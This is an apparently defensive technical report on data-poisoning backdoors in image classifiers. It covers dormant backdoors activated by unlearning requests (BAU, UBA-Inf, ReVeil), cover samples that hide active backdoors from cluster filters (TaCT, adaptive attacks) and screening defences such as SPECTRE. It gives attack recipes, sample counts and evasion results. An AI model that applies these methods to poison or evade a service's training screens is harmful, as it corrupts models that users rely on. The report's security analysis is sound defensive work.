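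BAU's camouflage samples also carry a more visible trigger than its backdoor samples. Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered the ASR more effectively, which may help explain how 100 camouflage samples kept the ASR at 0.45% despite 300 backdoor samples.

The estimate can also be too low. On handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues' version of BAU used 240 backdoor samples and 600 camouflage samples. The estimate was 29%, but the measured ASR was 90.14%, so the camouflage barely suppressed the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues had reported only 4.84% on the same digits with 50 backdoor and 150 camouflage samples. The two groups used different models and settings, and it isn't clear which difference caused the failure. So an operator who finds both kinds of sample can't calculate from their numbers how strongly the backdoor is suppressed.

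### What happens when only some of the camouflage is deleted

The attack success rate (ASR) rises late in the deletion. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. each deleted the camouflage samples a tenth at a time and retrained CIFAR-10 models after each deletion. Both started with three backdoor samples per camouflage sample, so the estimate is the same for both.

| Camouflage deleted | Estimate | BAU | UBA-Inf |
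|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.45% | 21.94% |
| 50% | 86% | 5.24% | 32.81% |
| 80% | 94% | 40.17% | 70.59% |
| 90% | 97% | 57.87% | 86.92% |
| All | 100% | 77.66% | 100% |

Deleting the first half of BAU's camouflage samples raised the attack success rate by less than 5 percentage points, while deleting the last fifth raised it by more than 37. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Averaged over their four image datasets, deleting the first half of the camouflage samples added 9.61 points and deleting the second half added 71.97.

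An attacker who spreads deletion requests over several weeks would therefore change the model's behaviour very little at first. Forty remaining camouflage samples still noticeably weakened UBA-Inf's 600 backdoor samples, so a service that has already carried out most of the deletions can limit the attack by holding the last few for review. These results come from full retraining, and approximate unlearning methods can react quite differently to a partial deletion, as the 2026 attacks described below show.

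### How UBA-Inf strengthens its camouflage

Huang and colleagues start from plain camouflage samples and adjust their pixels. The attacker trains a stand-in model on similar pictures together with his own samples. He then uses influence functions, which some approximate unlearning methods also use, to estimate how a tiny change to a camouflage sample would alter the trained model's loss on the backdoor samples. When this loss is higher, the model is less likely to label a marked frog as an airplane. He therefore shifts the pixels slightly to raise the loss, updates the stand-in model, and repeats both steps, keeping the total change too small to notice.

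Each camouflage sample then offsets more backdoor samples than it otherwise would. At the same sample counts, the attack success rate before deletion was lower with UBA-Inf than with the UBA-Inf paper's version of BAU: 21.94% versus 36.71% on CIFAR-10, 22.15% versus 28.44% on traffic signs, and 16.57% versus 37.95% on the reduced ImageNet. Some of that improvement could come from other differences between the two kinds of camouflage, since the comparison doesn't isolate the influence step.

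After full retraining on CIFAR-10 without the camouflage samples, BAU and UBA-Inf both reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, as expected. After approximate unlearning with PUMA, BAU reached 50.10% and UBA-Inf 80.44%. UBA-Inf's camouflage is designed to have a larger effect on the trigger, so subtracting that effect probably changes the weights more.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of influence functions assumes a simpler model than a deep network, but they need only a useful direction for the pixel changes. The stand-in model also doesn't have to match the service's model. Across nine combinations of three stand-in models and three target models on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 16% to 29% before deletion and 74% to 90% after unlearning with PUMA.

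### How much the attacker has to know

*Hidden Poison* (2022), by Di, Douglas and colleagues, introduced the idea of activating an attack through deletion. Their attack makes the model misclassify one chosen test picture once the camouflage samples are deleted. It has no trigger that works on other pictures, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used here. The attacker adjusts his training pictures so that their gradients push the weights in the direction he wants. This requires full access to the model, which a contributor to a hosted service rarely has.

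BAU removed this requirement in 2023. The attacker chooses a fixed trigger and adds it to his own pictures, without knowing anything about the model or the other training data. UBA-Inf requires somewhat more preparation, since the attacker needs a stand-in model and pictures similar to the service's. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set aside 10% of the original training set for the attacker, or 5,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. This data came from the same source as the service's, which a real attacker might find hard to match for, say, medical scans.

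ReVeil, published in 2025, again works without a stand-in model. Alam and colleagues argue that an attacker may not even be able to query the target model. They give the example of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces and trains on pictures from the public web. An outsider could influence those pictures without any access to the model. After exact unlearning, ReVeil's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 99.31% over the four triggers.

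An attacker without access can't check whether his camouflage works before the operator tests the model, and if it doesn't work, the backdoor will be active during that test. The same ratio of samples gave an attack success rate of 17.70% for the patch on CIFAR-10 and 7.57% on traffic signs, and plain camouflage failed altogether in one experiment on digits.

*BadFU* (2025) applies the same idea to federated training, in which participants train the model on their own devices and send only the resulting changes to the service. A dishonest participant trains on backdoor and camouflage samples together, then later asks the service to unlearn the camouflage samples. The service never receives the samples, so its operator has no pictures or labels to inspect.

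### Dormant backdoors with correct labels

UBA-Inf also works with clean-label triggers, though how well depends heavily on the task. Huang and colleagues combined it with the attack of Turner and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, deleting the camouflage samples through full retraining raised the attack success rate from 21.57% to 91.81%. On traffic signs, the rate reached only 5.15% after deletion.

In a July 2026 preprint, Zhao and colleagues design the clean-label trigger and the camouflage together. The attacker trains two image-generating networks, one that produces a faint trigger for each picture and another that produces the camouflage. To simulate the service, the attacker trains a stand-in model and then deletes some of the camouflage. The attacker trains the trigger network to produce triggers that have no effect before this simulated deletion and a strong effect afterwards, and trains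 the camouflage network to produce pictures whose training gradients oppose those that would link the trigger to the target class.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, about 500 pictures (1% of the training set) were backdoor samples and about 1,500 (3%) were camouflage samples. When Zhao and colleagues deleted only 250 of the camouflage samples using a first-order approximate method, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 12.67% to 87.87%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.35% to 83.24%, a drop that an operator should notice.

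Their control experiments help to separate the effect of removing camouflage from the general damage that the unlearning method does to the model.

| Training data | Pictures used for unlearning | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data only | Random honest pictures | 3.93% | 7.29% |
| With backdoor samples | Random honest pictures | 60.72% | 83.64% |
| With backdoor and camouflage samples | Unaltered originals of the camouflage pictures | 12.67% | 36.78% |
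| With backdoor and camouflage samples | Camouflage samples | 12.67% | 87.87% |

In the third row, about 24 of the 75 points appear even when the service applies the same update to the unaltered originals. Removing the camouflage accounts for most of the increase, but the approximate method adds to it. In the second row, unlearning random honest pictures raised the ASR of an active backdoor by 23 points, so deletion requests from honest users might also strengthen an existing backdoor if the service uses a method this rough.

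The result for exact unlearning is harder to explain. Using SISA with two shards, Zhao and colleagues report that the ASR rose from 8.91% to 89.01% after the same 250 deletions. If the rates refer to the whole training set, about 1,250 camouflage samples remained, or 2.5 for every backdoor sample. In their test of different ratios, a model trained with two camouflage samples per backdoor sample had an ASR of only 21.84%. Retraining with 2.5 should give a similar or lower figure. Huang and colleagues also found that deleting a fifth of UBA-Inf's camouflage and retraining raised the ASR by only about two points. The 250 deleted samples might have been unusually effective, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results with approximate methods are more convincing.

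Zhao and colleagues also compared their attack with UNCLEAN, a clean-label attack that Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P published in 2025. In the original version of UNCLEAN, the attacker asks the service to forget unaltered versions of his poisoned pictures, which he never submitted for training. A service that matches requests to its upload records would reject these requests. When Zhao and colleagues instead used pictures that were in the training set, UNCLEAN's ASR rose from 21.28% to 39.45% with the first-order method.

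### Using deletion to erase a backdoor

An attacker can also use deletion to hide an attack. *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, by Song, Zhao and colleagues (AAAI 2026), shows this with a backdoor that has no camouflage and is active from the start. After using it, the attacker asks the service to delete some of his backdoor samples, which largely removes the backdoor before anyone investigates. The method resembles that of the July preprint, with which the paper shares two authors, but it trains the trigger network so that deletion weakens the backdoor instead of activating it.

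On CIFAR-10, backdoor samples with correct labels made up 5% of the training data, and the attacker deleted 250 of them. Deletion with a first-order method lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 98.36% to 25.12% and accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 90.05%. When Song and colleagues designed the trigger for UnrollSGD, another approximate method, and deleted the samples with UnrollSGD, the ASR fell from 97.33% to 0.11%, but accuracy fell by almost 11 points.

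This attack appears to depend on inaccurate unlearning. If 5% means 2,500 backdoor samples, 2,250 remain after the deletion, and a model retrained with them should still have the backdoor. In the same study, 3% backdoor samples, or about 1,500 pictures, gave an attack success rate of 89.93%. Song and colleagues tested only approximate methods, which evidently removed more than the effect of the 250 deleted pictures. A service that retrains fully would probably keep both the backdoor and the evidence of it, although full retraining is also the most reliable way to activate a dormant backdoor.

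The table compares the main attacks on CIFAR-10. Shares are relative to its 50,000 original training pictures.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides his own uploads | Backdoor + camouflage samples | Unlearning method | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAU (2023) | Nothing | 300 + 100 (0.8%) | Full retraining | 0.45% | 77.66% |
| UBA-Inf with a patch (2024) | Similar pictures and a stand-in model | 600 + 200 (1.6%) | Full retraining | 21.94% | 100% |
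| ReVeil with a patch (2025) | Nothing | 500 + 2,500 (6%) | Exact unlearning | 17.70% | About 99%, averaged over four triggers |
| Clean-label dormant backdoor (2026) | Similar pictures and stand-in models | 500 + 1,500 (4%) | First-order approximation | 12.67% | 87.87% |
| Erasable backdoor (2026) | Similar pictures and stand-in models | 2,500 + 0 (5%) | First-order approximation | 98.36% | 25.12% |

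### Reviving a backdoor under continual training

Huang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use deletion to reverse the gradual loss of a backdoor under continual training. They trained a model on clean data for ten updates, added 400 backdoor samples over the next two, and then used only clean data. For an ordinary patch attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell below 50% within about one update (20 epochs, or passes through the training data) of the last backdoor samples.

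To test UBA-Inf, the researchers added 200 camouflage samples during the first of the two updates with backdoor samples. The attack success rate (ASR) later declined in much the same way. When it had fallen to 50%, they deleted the camouflage with an approximate method, and the ASR immediately rose to a new peak. It then stayed at around 70% to 80% for a while and took about 80 epochs to fall below 50% again. The backdoor therefore outlasted roughly four more updates instead of one, which is the basis for the claim that UBA-Inf makes a backdoor four times as persistent. The researchers found a similar effect on handwritten digits that they rotated differently for each update, so that the new data also changed in appearance.

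This experiment doesn't show a backdoor that is both dormant and long-lasting. The second update contained backdoor samples but no new camouflage, and the ASR was above 50% before it declined. An operator who tested the right trigger during that period would have found the backdoor. The comparison also gives UBA-Inf an extra intervention, since the ordinary attacker does nothing after his last upload. He could have sent another batch of backdoor samples when the ASR reached 50%, and the study doesn't compare what that would require with what the camouflage and the deletion request require.

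The time since a contributor's last upload is a poor measure of safety. A deletion request can revive a backdoor that has faded, without giving the operator any new suspicious data to inspect. The attacker only needs to query the model occasionally with a few pictures containing the trigger and file the request when the attack success rate gets low.

### How many pictures the attacks require

Some of these attacks would be difficult for an ordinary contributor to carry out. Alam and colleagues set the number of WaNet backdoor samples to 10% of the clean data and added five camouflage samples for each. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 clean pictures, that means about 5,000 backdoor samples and 25,000 camouflage samples. The attacker therefore supplies 37.5% of the training data, then asks the service to delete the camouflage samples, which are nearly a third of the total. With a quota of 20 pictures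 per account, he would need at least 1,500 accounts. The patch version needs about 3,000 pictures, or 150 accounts, which is still several times as many as BAU or UBA-Inf needs.

Clean-label attacks can require an implausible share of one class even when their share of the whole training set looks modest. The backdoor samples must all come from the target class, which in the CIFAR-10 tests was airplanes, with only 5,000 pictures. When Huang and colleagues combined UBA-Inf with the attack of Turner and colleagues, backdoor samples made up 6% of the training set, or 3,000 airplanes. With five shards they used 10%, as many pictures as the whole class contains. On handwritten digits they used 8%, or 4,800 pictures, although each digit has only roughly 6,000. Huang and colleagues say they generally kept the attacker's total below 5% of the training data, but these settings exceed that.

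The 2026 attacks need less data, but still a noticeable share of one class. The erasable backdoor of Song and colleagues used about half of the airplane images in its main experiment. With a tenth as many backdoor samples, around 250, its attack success rate before deletion fell to 69.73%. Zhao and colleagues used about 500 airplane images, a tenth of the class. An operator is more likely to notice such uploads by measuring each contributor's share of every class than by looking only at the total.

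The low sample counts of BAU and of UBA-Inf with a patch are harder to dismiss, and both attacks worked after full retraining. Their main weakness, as tested, is that they still need hundreds of false labels.

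## Cover samples that hide an active backdoor from data filters

An attacker can also use camouflage samples to protect a backdoor that works as soon as the service releases its model, without a deletion request. These cover samples hide the backdoor samples from data filters, which pick out suspicious training examples.

### Backdoor samples as a separate cluster

A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the last layer chooses a class from that vector. After a simple patch attack, the model labels both a real airplane and a frog with a checkerboard patch as "airplane", but for different reasons, so their feature vectors usually differ. Many filters rely on the assumption that this difference makes backdoor samples form a cluster apart from the clean samples of the target class. Qi and colleagues call this assumption latent separability.

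In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) show how strongly a trigger can dominate the features. They added a trigger to 200 pictures of one kind of traffic sign, 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them as the target class. The trained model then assigned 54.6% of triggered pictures from all classes to the target class. The figure was 98.7% when they pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the classes. The trigger was enough on its own unless the rest of the picture clearly showed another class.

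### The spectral-signature score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the assumption into a score. The service first trains a model on all its data, including any backdoor samples, and then examines one class at a time. If $R(x_i)$ is the feature vector of picture $x_i$ and $\hat{R}$ is the average for its class, the score is

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$$

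The vector $v$ is the top singular direction, along which the centred feature vectors vary most. A compact group of pictures far from the rest of the class adds variance in its direction, so $v$ tends to point towards that group and its members get high scores. The service deletes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model from scratch.

Suppose ten pictures are labeled "airplane" and each has a feature vector of two numbers. Eight pictures are real airplanes and two are backdoor samples at (5, 0). The average vector is (1, 0) and the vectors vary most in the horizontal direction, so the score is the squared horizontal distance from 1. The last column of the table shows what happens if the backdoor samples lie at (1.5, 0) instead.

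| Pictures | Feature vector | Score, backdoor samples at (5, 0) | Score, backdoor samples at (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 airplanes | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 airplanes | (−1, 0) | 4 | 1.69 |
| 2 airplanes | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 airplanes | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| 2 backdoor samples | as in the column heading | 16 | 1.44 |

Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times as many pictures as the maximum number of backdoor samples they expect, which here means deleting three. The filter deletes both backdoor samples and one airplane when the backdoor samples are at (5, 0), but only one backdoor sample and two airplanes when they are at (1.5, 0).

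Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of backdoor samples in the class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the backdoor samples and of the clean samples in any direction. The score should separate the two groups reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. This condition requires the averages to be about $7.7\sigma$ apart at a share of 10%, and about $14\sigma$ apart at 3%. The constant is not tight, so the filter can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small attack is harder to find.

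In the main CIFAR-10 results, the attacks used 250 or 500 backdoor samples, and the filter removed all of them in nine of 16 runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same score did not work when computed on raw pixels, so the service has to train a model before it can screen the data. The service also loses data from honest users, because it doesn't know which class the attacker chose. If it allows for 250 backdoor samples, it deletes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 pictures come from honest users.

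### Activation clustering

Another filter looks for the second cluster directly. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, collect the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for every training picture and group them by label. They compress each picture's outputs to ten numbers, then use the k-means algorithm to split each class into two clusters.

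K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the operator must still decide whether either is suspicious. Their relative size is a quick sign. The clean classes that Chen and colleagues examined split between evenly and 70 to 30, while classes with 15% backdoor samples split 85 to 15. Another sign is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually higher for poisoned ones, with some overlap. The most reliable but slowest test was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the pictures in that cluster. If the new model classifies pictures labeled "airplane" as frogs, the cluster probably consists of backdoor samples.

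When backdoor samples made up 10% of each class of handwritten digits, the clusters separated them from the clean samples almost perfectly, while clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. The method also found every doctored film review in a text collection where positive reviews ended in a made-up signature and were labeled "negative". These attacks were large compared with the one Qi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, where the 150 backdoor samples are about 3% of the target class.

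Cover samples can get a backdoor past Chen and colleagues' filter. To evade the filter, a contributor who doesn't control the training would have to supply backdoor samples whose features resemble those of the target class. Cover samples are a simple way to do this, though Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way around their filter.

### Why correct labels merge the clusters

A model that predicts "airplane" whenever the checkerboard is present has a large loss on cover samples, which carry the checkerboard with correct labels. To fit all the data, it has to combine the checkerboard with other features of the picture. The feature vectors of the backdoor samples then depend less on the trigger and more on ordinary picture content, which brings them closer to those of the clean airplanes. In the numerical example, this is the move from (5, 0) to (1.5, 0).

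In their targeted contamination attack (TaCT), Tang and colleagues take all the backdoor samples from one source class and the cover samples from other classes. The model should therefore learn a definite rule that the trigger works only on the source class. In face recognition, for example, a dishonest system administrator could wear the trigger to pass as the chief executive, but it would do nothing for anyone else.

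Backdoor samples made up 2% of the traffic sign training set. With 0.1% cover samples, about 40 pictures, the ASR on the source class was 97.0%, but the trigger also worked on 12.1% of pictures from other classes. With 1% cover samples, the ASR on the source class was 98.0%, and the trigger worked on 4.7% of pictures from other classes. In that second case, if all 43 classes had equally many test pictures, the ASR over every class except the target would be about 7%, so a low overall ASR doesn't rule out this type of attack.

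Tang and colleagues then tested activation clustering at a setting that caught 95% of the poisoned classes. It gave no false alarms against ordinary backdoors, but against TaCT it wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10, where the attack used 1,000 backdoor samples and 1,500 cover samples. An operator could hardly act on that many false alarms. Tang and colleagues designed another filter of this family, SCAn, to detect TaCT. It also uses information from the other classes, and it made almost no errors.

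### Attacks that work on every class

To hide a backdoor that works on pictures from any class, Qi and colleagues add the trigger to pictures from all classes, relabel some, and keep the original labels on the rest, which serve as cover samples. No rule separates the two groups, so the model has to fit an arbitrary boundary that depends on the trigger and on the details of individual pictures.

Cover samples also suppress the backdoor, as the dormant attacks show, so the attacker must offset their effect. Qi and colleagues put weakened versions of the trigger into the training data and use a stronger one on the released model. They also vary the trigger from sample to sample, which makes the backdoor samples less likely to form a compact cluster. Adaptive-Blend does this with a pattern blended across the whole picture, and Adaptive-Patch does it with small patches.

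The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. Each attack used 150 backdoor samples, or 0.3% of the training set. "Removed" is the share of backdoor samples that the filter deleted.

| Attack | Cover samples | ASR without a filter | Removed by spectral signatures | ASR after retraining | Removed by activation clustering | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 1.1% |
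| Blended pattern | 0 | 89.0% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 0% | 87.8% |
| TaCT | 150 | 96.5% | 62.9% | 96.4% | 33.1% | 65.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 76.5% | 13.3% | 62.0% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 300 | 97.5% | 10.0% | 93.1% | 0% | 97.5% |

Spectral signatures found 10% to 13% of the backdoor samples in the two adaptive attacks, which is not much better than chance because it also deleted about 4.5% of the clean pictures. Activation clustering found none. It also missed the plain blended pattern, which had no cover samples, so its failure against Adaptive-Blend is weak evidence that the cover samples helped. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of plain blended samples to 300, activation clustering removed 85.3% of them.

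For TaCT, the average of 33.1% probably comes from one run in which the filter removed nearly all the backdoor samples and two in which it removed none. That split would also give an average ASR after retraining close to the reported 65.2%. If so, an operator who runs the filter once would remove either nearly all the backdoor samples or none of them.

The share of backdoor samples removed can also be misleading. Spectral signatures left about 56 of TaCT's 150 backdoor samples in the training data, and the ASR hardly changed. Tran and colleagues had 57 backdoor samples left in their worst run, but the ASR fell to 2.0%. Their triggers were small marks, some only one pixel, while this version of TaCT used a fully opaque square, which a model can probably learn from fewer examples. A filter has helped only if the ASR falls after retraining, and an operator normally can't measure the ASR.

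A comparison using the same patches with and without cover samples gives the clearest evidence of their effect. Without cover samples, spectral signatures removed 62.7% of the backdoor samples, and SPECTRE, a later and stronger filter of the same family, removed 94.7%. With cover samples, spectral signatures removed 10.0% and SPECTRE removed 0%. Adding the cover samples lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 98.8%.

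### The cost to the attacker

Hiding a blended pattern is more expensive. Qi and colleagues kept the 150 backdoor samples of Adaptive-Blend fixed and varied the number of cover samples:

| Cover samples | ASR without a filter | Backdoor samples removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% |
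| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Adding more than about 200 cover samples gives the attacker no further advantage against this filter, and each further batch lowers the ASR. The attack also needs the weakened training triggers. When Qi and colleagues used the same full trigger in training and testing, with 150 samples of each kind, the ASR was only 52.1%, close to the 50% that the estimate $p/(p+c)$ gives for equal numbers of backdoor and camouflage samples. SPECTRE then removed 28.0% of the backdoor samples, and retraining cut the ASR to 32.5%.

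Cover samples also double or triple the number of uploads, to 300 or 450 pictures. Both totals are still below 1% of CIFAR-10 and would require 15 or 23 accounts at 20 pictures each. When the number of backdoor samples reached around 1,000, with cover samples in proportion, the filters began to find the adaptive attacks again, because the model learns a strong response to such a frequent trigger.

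How well the attack stays hidden also depends on things the contributor may not know. With a different network, VGG-16, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of Adaptive-Blend's backdoor samples and 53.3% of Adaptive-Patch's. On traffic signs, the method removed 43.0% and 74.4%, respectively, but also deleted 18% and 25% of the clean pictures. Activation clustering removed none of the adaptive backdoor samples in any of these tests. Even on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues could still find a direction in which backdoor and clean samples differed when they knew which were which, though the two groups overlapped much more than in ordinary attacks.

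TaCT and both adaptive attacks still depend on false labels. Cover samples do not hide these labels, so a label check may find backdoor samples that a cluster filter misses.

### What has changed since 2025

Newer attacks are designed to bring the clusters together without cover samples, but the idea is older. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described backdoor samples with plausible labels and no visible trigger. It reported that spectral signatures found none of them for most pairs of classes, even when the filter was given the class to examine. In *The Eminence in Shadow* (2026), Feng, Pu and colleagues optimise a faint trigger so that pictures carrying it have features close to the centre of the target class. They claim an ASR of at least 90% with backdoor samples making up no more than 0.01% of the training set, or five pictures at most on CIFAR-10.

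Five pictures are 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class. At that rate, the condition for spectral signatures would require a distance of about 77 standard deviations, so it offers no useful assurance against such an attack. The attacker still needs a stand-in model and some data of their own. A trigger optimised this way may also fool a model that has no backdoor, so the ASR on an untampered model is an important comparison.

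Merged clusters in a plot are weaker evidence. *DSBA* (2026) presents an attack on models that learn features without labels. In its plot of the features' main directions of variation, backdoor and clean samples form a single group, but they could still differ in directions that the plot leaves out, as they did in the adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues.

Some attacks hide the features by adding a term to the training loss, which a contributor cannot do. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested one such attack. Its defence retrained the model without the attacker's term, and the ASR fell from 80.84% to 1.90%. According to the paper, this happened because the concealment is hard to carry over to a model trained without that term. Cover samples are more relevant to a hosted service because they stay in the data and affect any model the service trains.

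One response has been to add evidence from outside the suspect model. The filter in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) also uses CLIP, a general image-and-text model that contributors to the service did not train. In a test with partial triggers of varying strength, modelled on Adaptive-Blend, the filter missed many backdoor samples but caught most of those with a strong trigger. The test did not add cover samples, so it does not show how well the filter handles the whole attack.

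Hiding the samples also doesn't necessarily hide the backdoor in the finished model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports 98% detection accuracy for a model scanner on Adaptive-Blend, where the attack success rate was 90.56%. However, *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that both adaptive attacks also evade TED, an older detector based on which samples are neighbours rather than how far apart they are. It proposes a stronger version of TED and harder attacks in which the target class varies.

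Some recent defenses still rely on the original assumption. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the spectral method for models of program code. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) starts repairing a model by looking for small, compact clusters, but does not separately measure how many backdoor samples this step finds. Tests have become more demanding, though. *SCR* (2026) includes Adaptive-Blend, TaCT and a version of WaNet with cover samples among its twelve attacks. An operator choosing a filter should look for results on attacks like these.

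*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoor samples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. Two filters that both look for clusters share an assumption, so they can fail together. Adding a label check or a model scanner to a cluster filter therefore helps more than adding a second cluster filter.

### Cover samples and dormant backdoors compared

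The same kind of training example serves both purposes, but it defeats different checks. The ASR figures below come from the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

| | Cover samples | Camouflage for a dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker hides | Which training examples are backdoor samples | The trigger's effect on the model |
| Which check it defeats | Filters that look for a separate cluster of features | Tests of the model's behaviour, to a large extent even with the right trigger |
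| ASR at release | 76.5% to 97.5% | 0.45% to 21.94% |
| How long it lasts | As long as the cover samples remain in the data used for screening and training | Until the attacker has enough of the camouflage deleted |
| Effect of deleting the samples and retraining | The backdoor stays active and becomes easier to find | The backdoor becomes active |

The two uses overlap. Adding cover samples to Adaptive-Blend steadily lowered its ASR, and a dormant attack with several camouflage samples per backdoor sample probably also merges the clusters to some extent. A filter that finds nothing before release is therefore weak evidence that neither attack is present.

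An attacker who uses cover samples to hide an active backdoor has good reason to leave them in the training data. Without them, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's backdoor samples, compared with 6.9% when they were present. But an attacker with a dormant backdoor has to delete the camouflage samples to activate it. Those samples may also have hidden the backdoor samples, so a cluster filter that found nothing before the deletion may find the backdoor samples if the operator runs it again on the retrained model.

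## Screening contributed data before training

No filter tested so far reliably finds every kind of camouflaged attack, so an operator needs several checks that fail for different reasons. They can run in this order:

1. Record where each example and its label came from.
2. Check the labels with people or a model that contributors cannot influence.
3. Run a data filter and store its score for every example.
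4. Add up the results of both checks for each contributor, and for each group of examples that share a visual pattern.
5. Hold back the suspicious contributions, then train and screen again without them.

Most filters in the third step need a model trained on the contributed data, including the backdoor samples. The operator trains this model only for screening and never releases it.

### Records and labels

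For screening, the log that traces a bad example back to its account also needs a fingerprint of each picture and information that may link accounts, such as a payment method or registration time. The fingerprint must survive small changes to the picture so that the operator can find near copies. The operator should also keep old scores, because a single batch of 20 pictures from an account may contain too little evidence.

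An independent label check comes before any filter because most of the attacks described so far depend on false labels, which camouflage samples do not hide. The small classifier that Turner and colleagues used in 2019 found about a fifth of their relabelled pictures, and a model trained on far more outside data should do better. An operator can estimate the share of false labels a check catches by deliberately mislabelling a few hundred trusted pictures and counting how many it flags. A small collection can also be reviewed entirely by hand, since 50,000 pictures take about 42 hours at three seconds each.

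A label check can stop an attack even if it misses some false labels. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with a one-pixel trigger. Its attack success rate was 89% with 250 backdoor samples and 63% with 125, and it stopped working at around 64. If a label check found 90% of UBA-Inf's 600 backdoor samples, 60 would remain, about the number at which the one-pixel attack failed. But a larger trigger probably needs fewer samples, so the operator can't treat 60 as safe.

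Clean-label attacks pass a check for wrong labels, so finding them requires other evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that mislabelled records are easier to detect during data inspection, which is one reason they kept every label correct in their dormant backdoor.

### How SPECTRE amplifies a weak signal

The spectral-signature score is based on the direction in which a class varies most, and backdoor samples may differ from clean ones in another direction. Suppose the feature vectors of real airplanes have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and that 5% of the pictures labelled "airplane" are backdoor samples centred 6 units above the real ones. The whole class then has a variance of about 100 horizontally and 2.7 vertically, so the score uses the horizontal direction, where the two groups look the same.

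SPECTRE first rescales the features so that the clean pictures vary equally in every direction. In the example, the horizontal variance drops to about 1 while the vertical variance stays at 2.7, so the backdoor samples now stand out. The operator doesn't know which pictures are clean, so SPECTRE estimates their average $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with statistical methods that tolerate a limited share of bad data. It works through these steps:

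1. Train a model on all the data, extract the feature vectors and identify the likely target class.
2. Compress that class's features to a smaller number of dimensions, because a reliable covariance estimate for thousands of dimensions would need far more pictures than a class contains.
3. Rescale each compressed vector $h_i$ to $\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$.
4. Score every picture, remove the highest scorers and retrain.

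The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2 - 1}\right)$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rescaled vectors and $I$ is the identity matrix. If $\alpha$ is zero, the score measures a picture's distance from the centre in all directions equally. If $\alpha$ is very large, only the direction with the most remaining variation counts. Hayase and colleagues use a value in between. In a one-pixel attack with 500 backdoor samples, their score left none of them in the data, compared with 3 for plain distance and 118 for the single direction.

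The older spectral method failed on CIFAR-10 when the one-pixel attack used between 64 and 256 backdoor samples. It removed so many clean images and so few backdoor samples that the retrained model had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than one trained without a filter. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of backdoor samples tested.

SPECTRE needs no trusted pictures, but the operator has to assume how many backdoor samples there are, and SPECTRE then removes 1.5 times that many samples. Its rescaling can only enlarge existing differences between backdoor samples and real airplanes, so it may help little if camouflage makes the model treat the two much alike.

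### Filters based on how a model learns

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for backdoor samples by how quickly a model fits each example. In a plain patch attack, the model learns the checkerboard patch easily, so the loss on backdoor samples falls early. As *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes it, ABL adds steps that raise the loss during early training, which helps isolate the examples whose loss stays low. It later trains the model to unlearn those examples. ABL needs no trusted data, but the operator chooses what share of the data to isolate.

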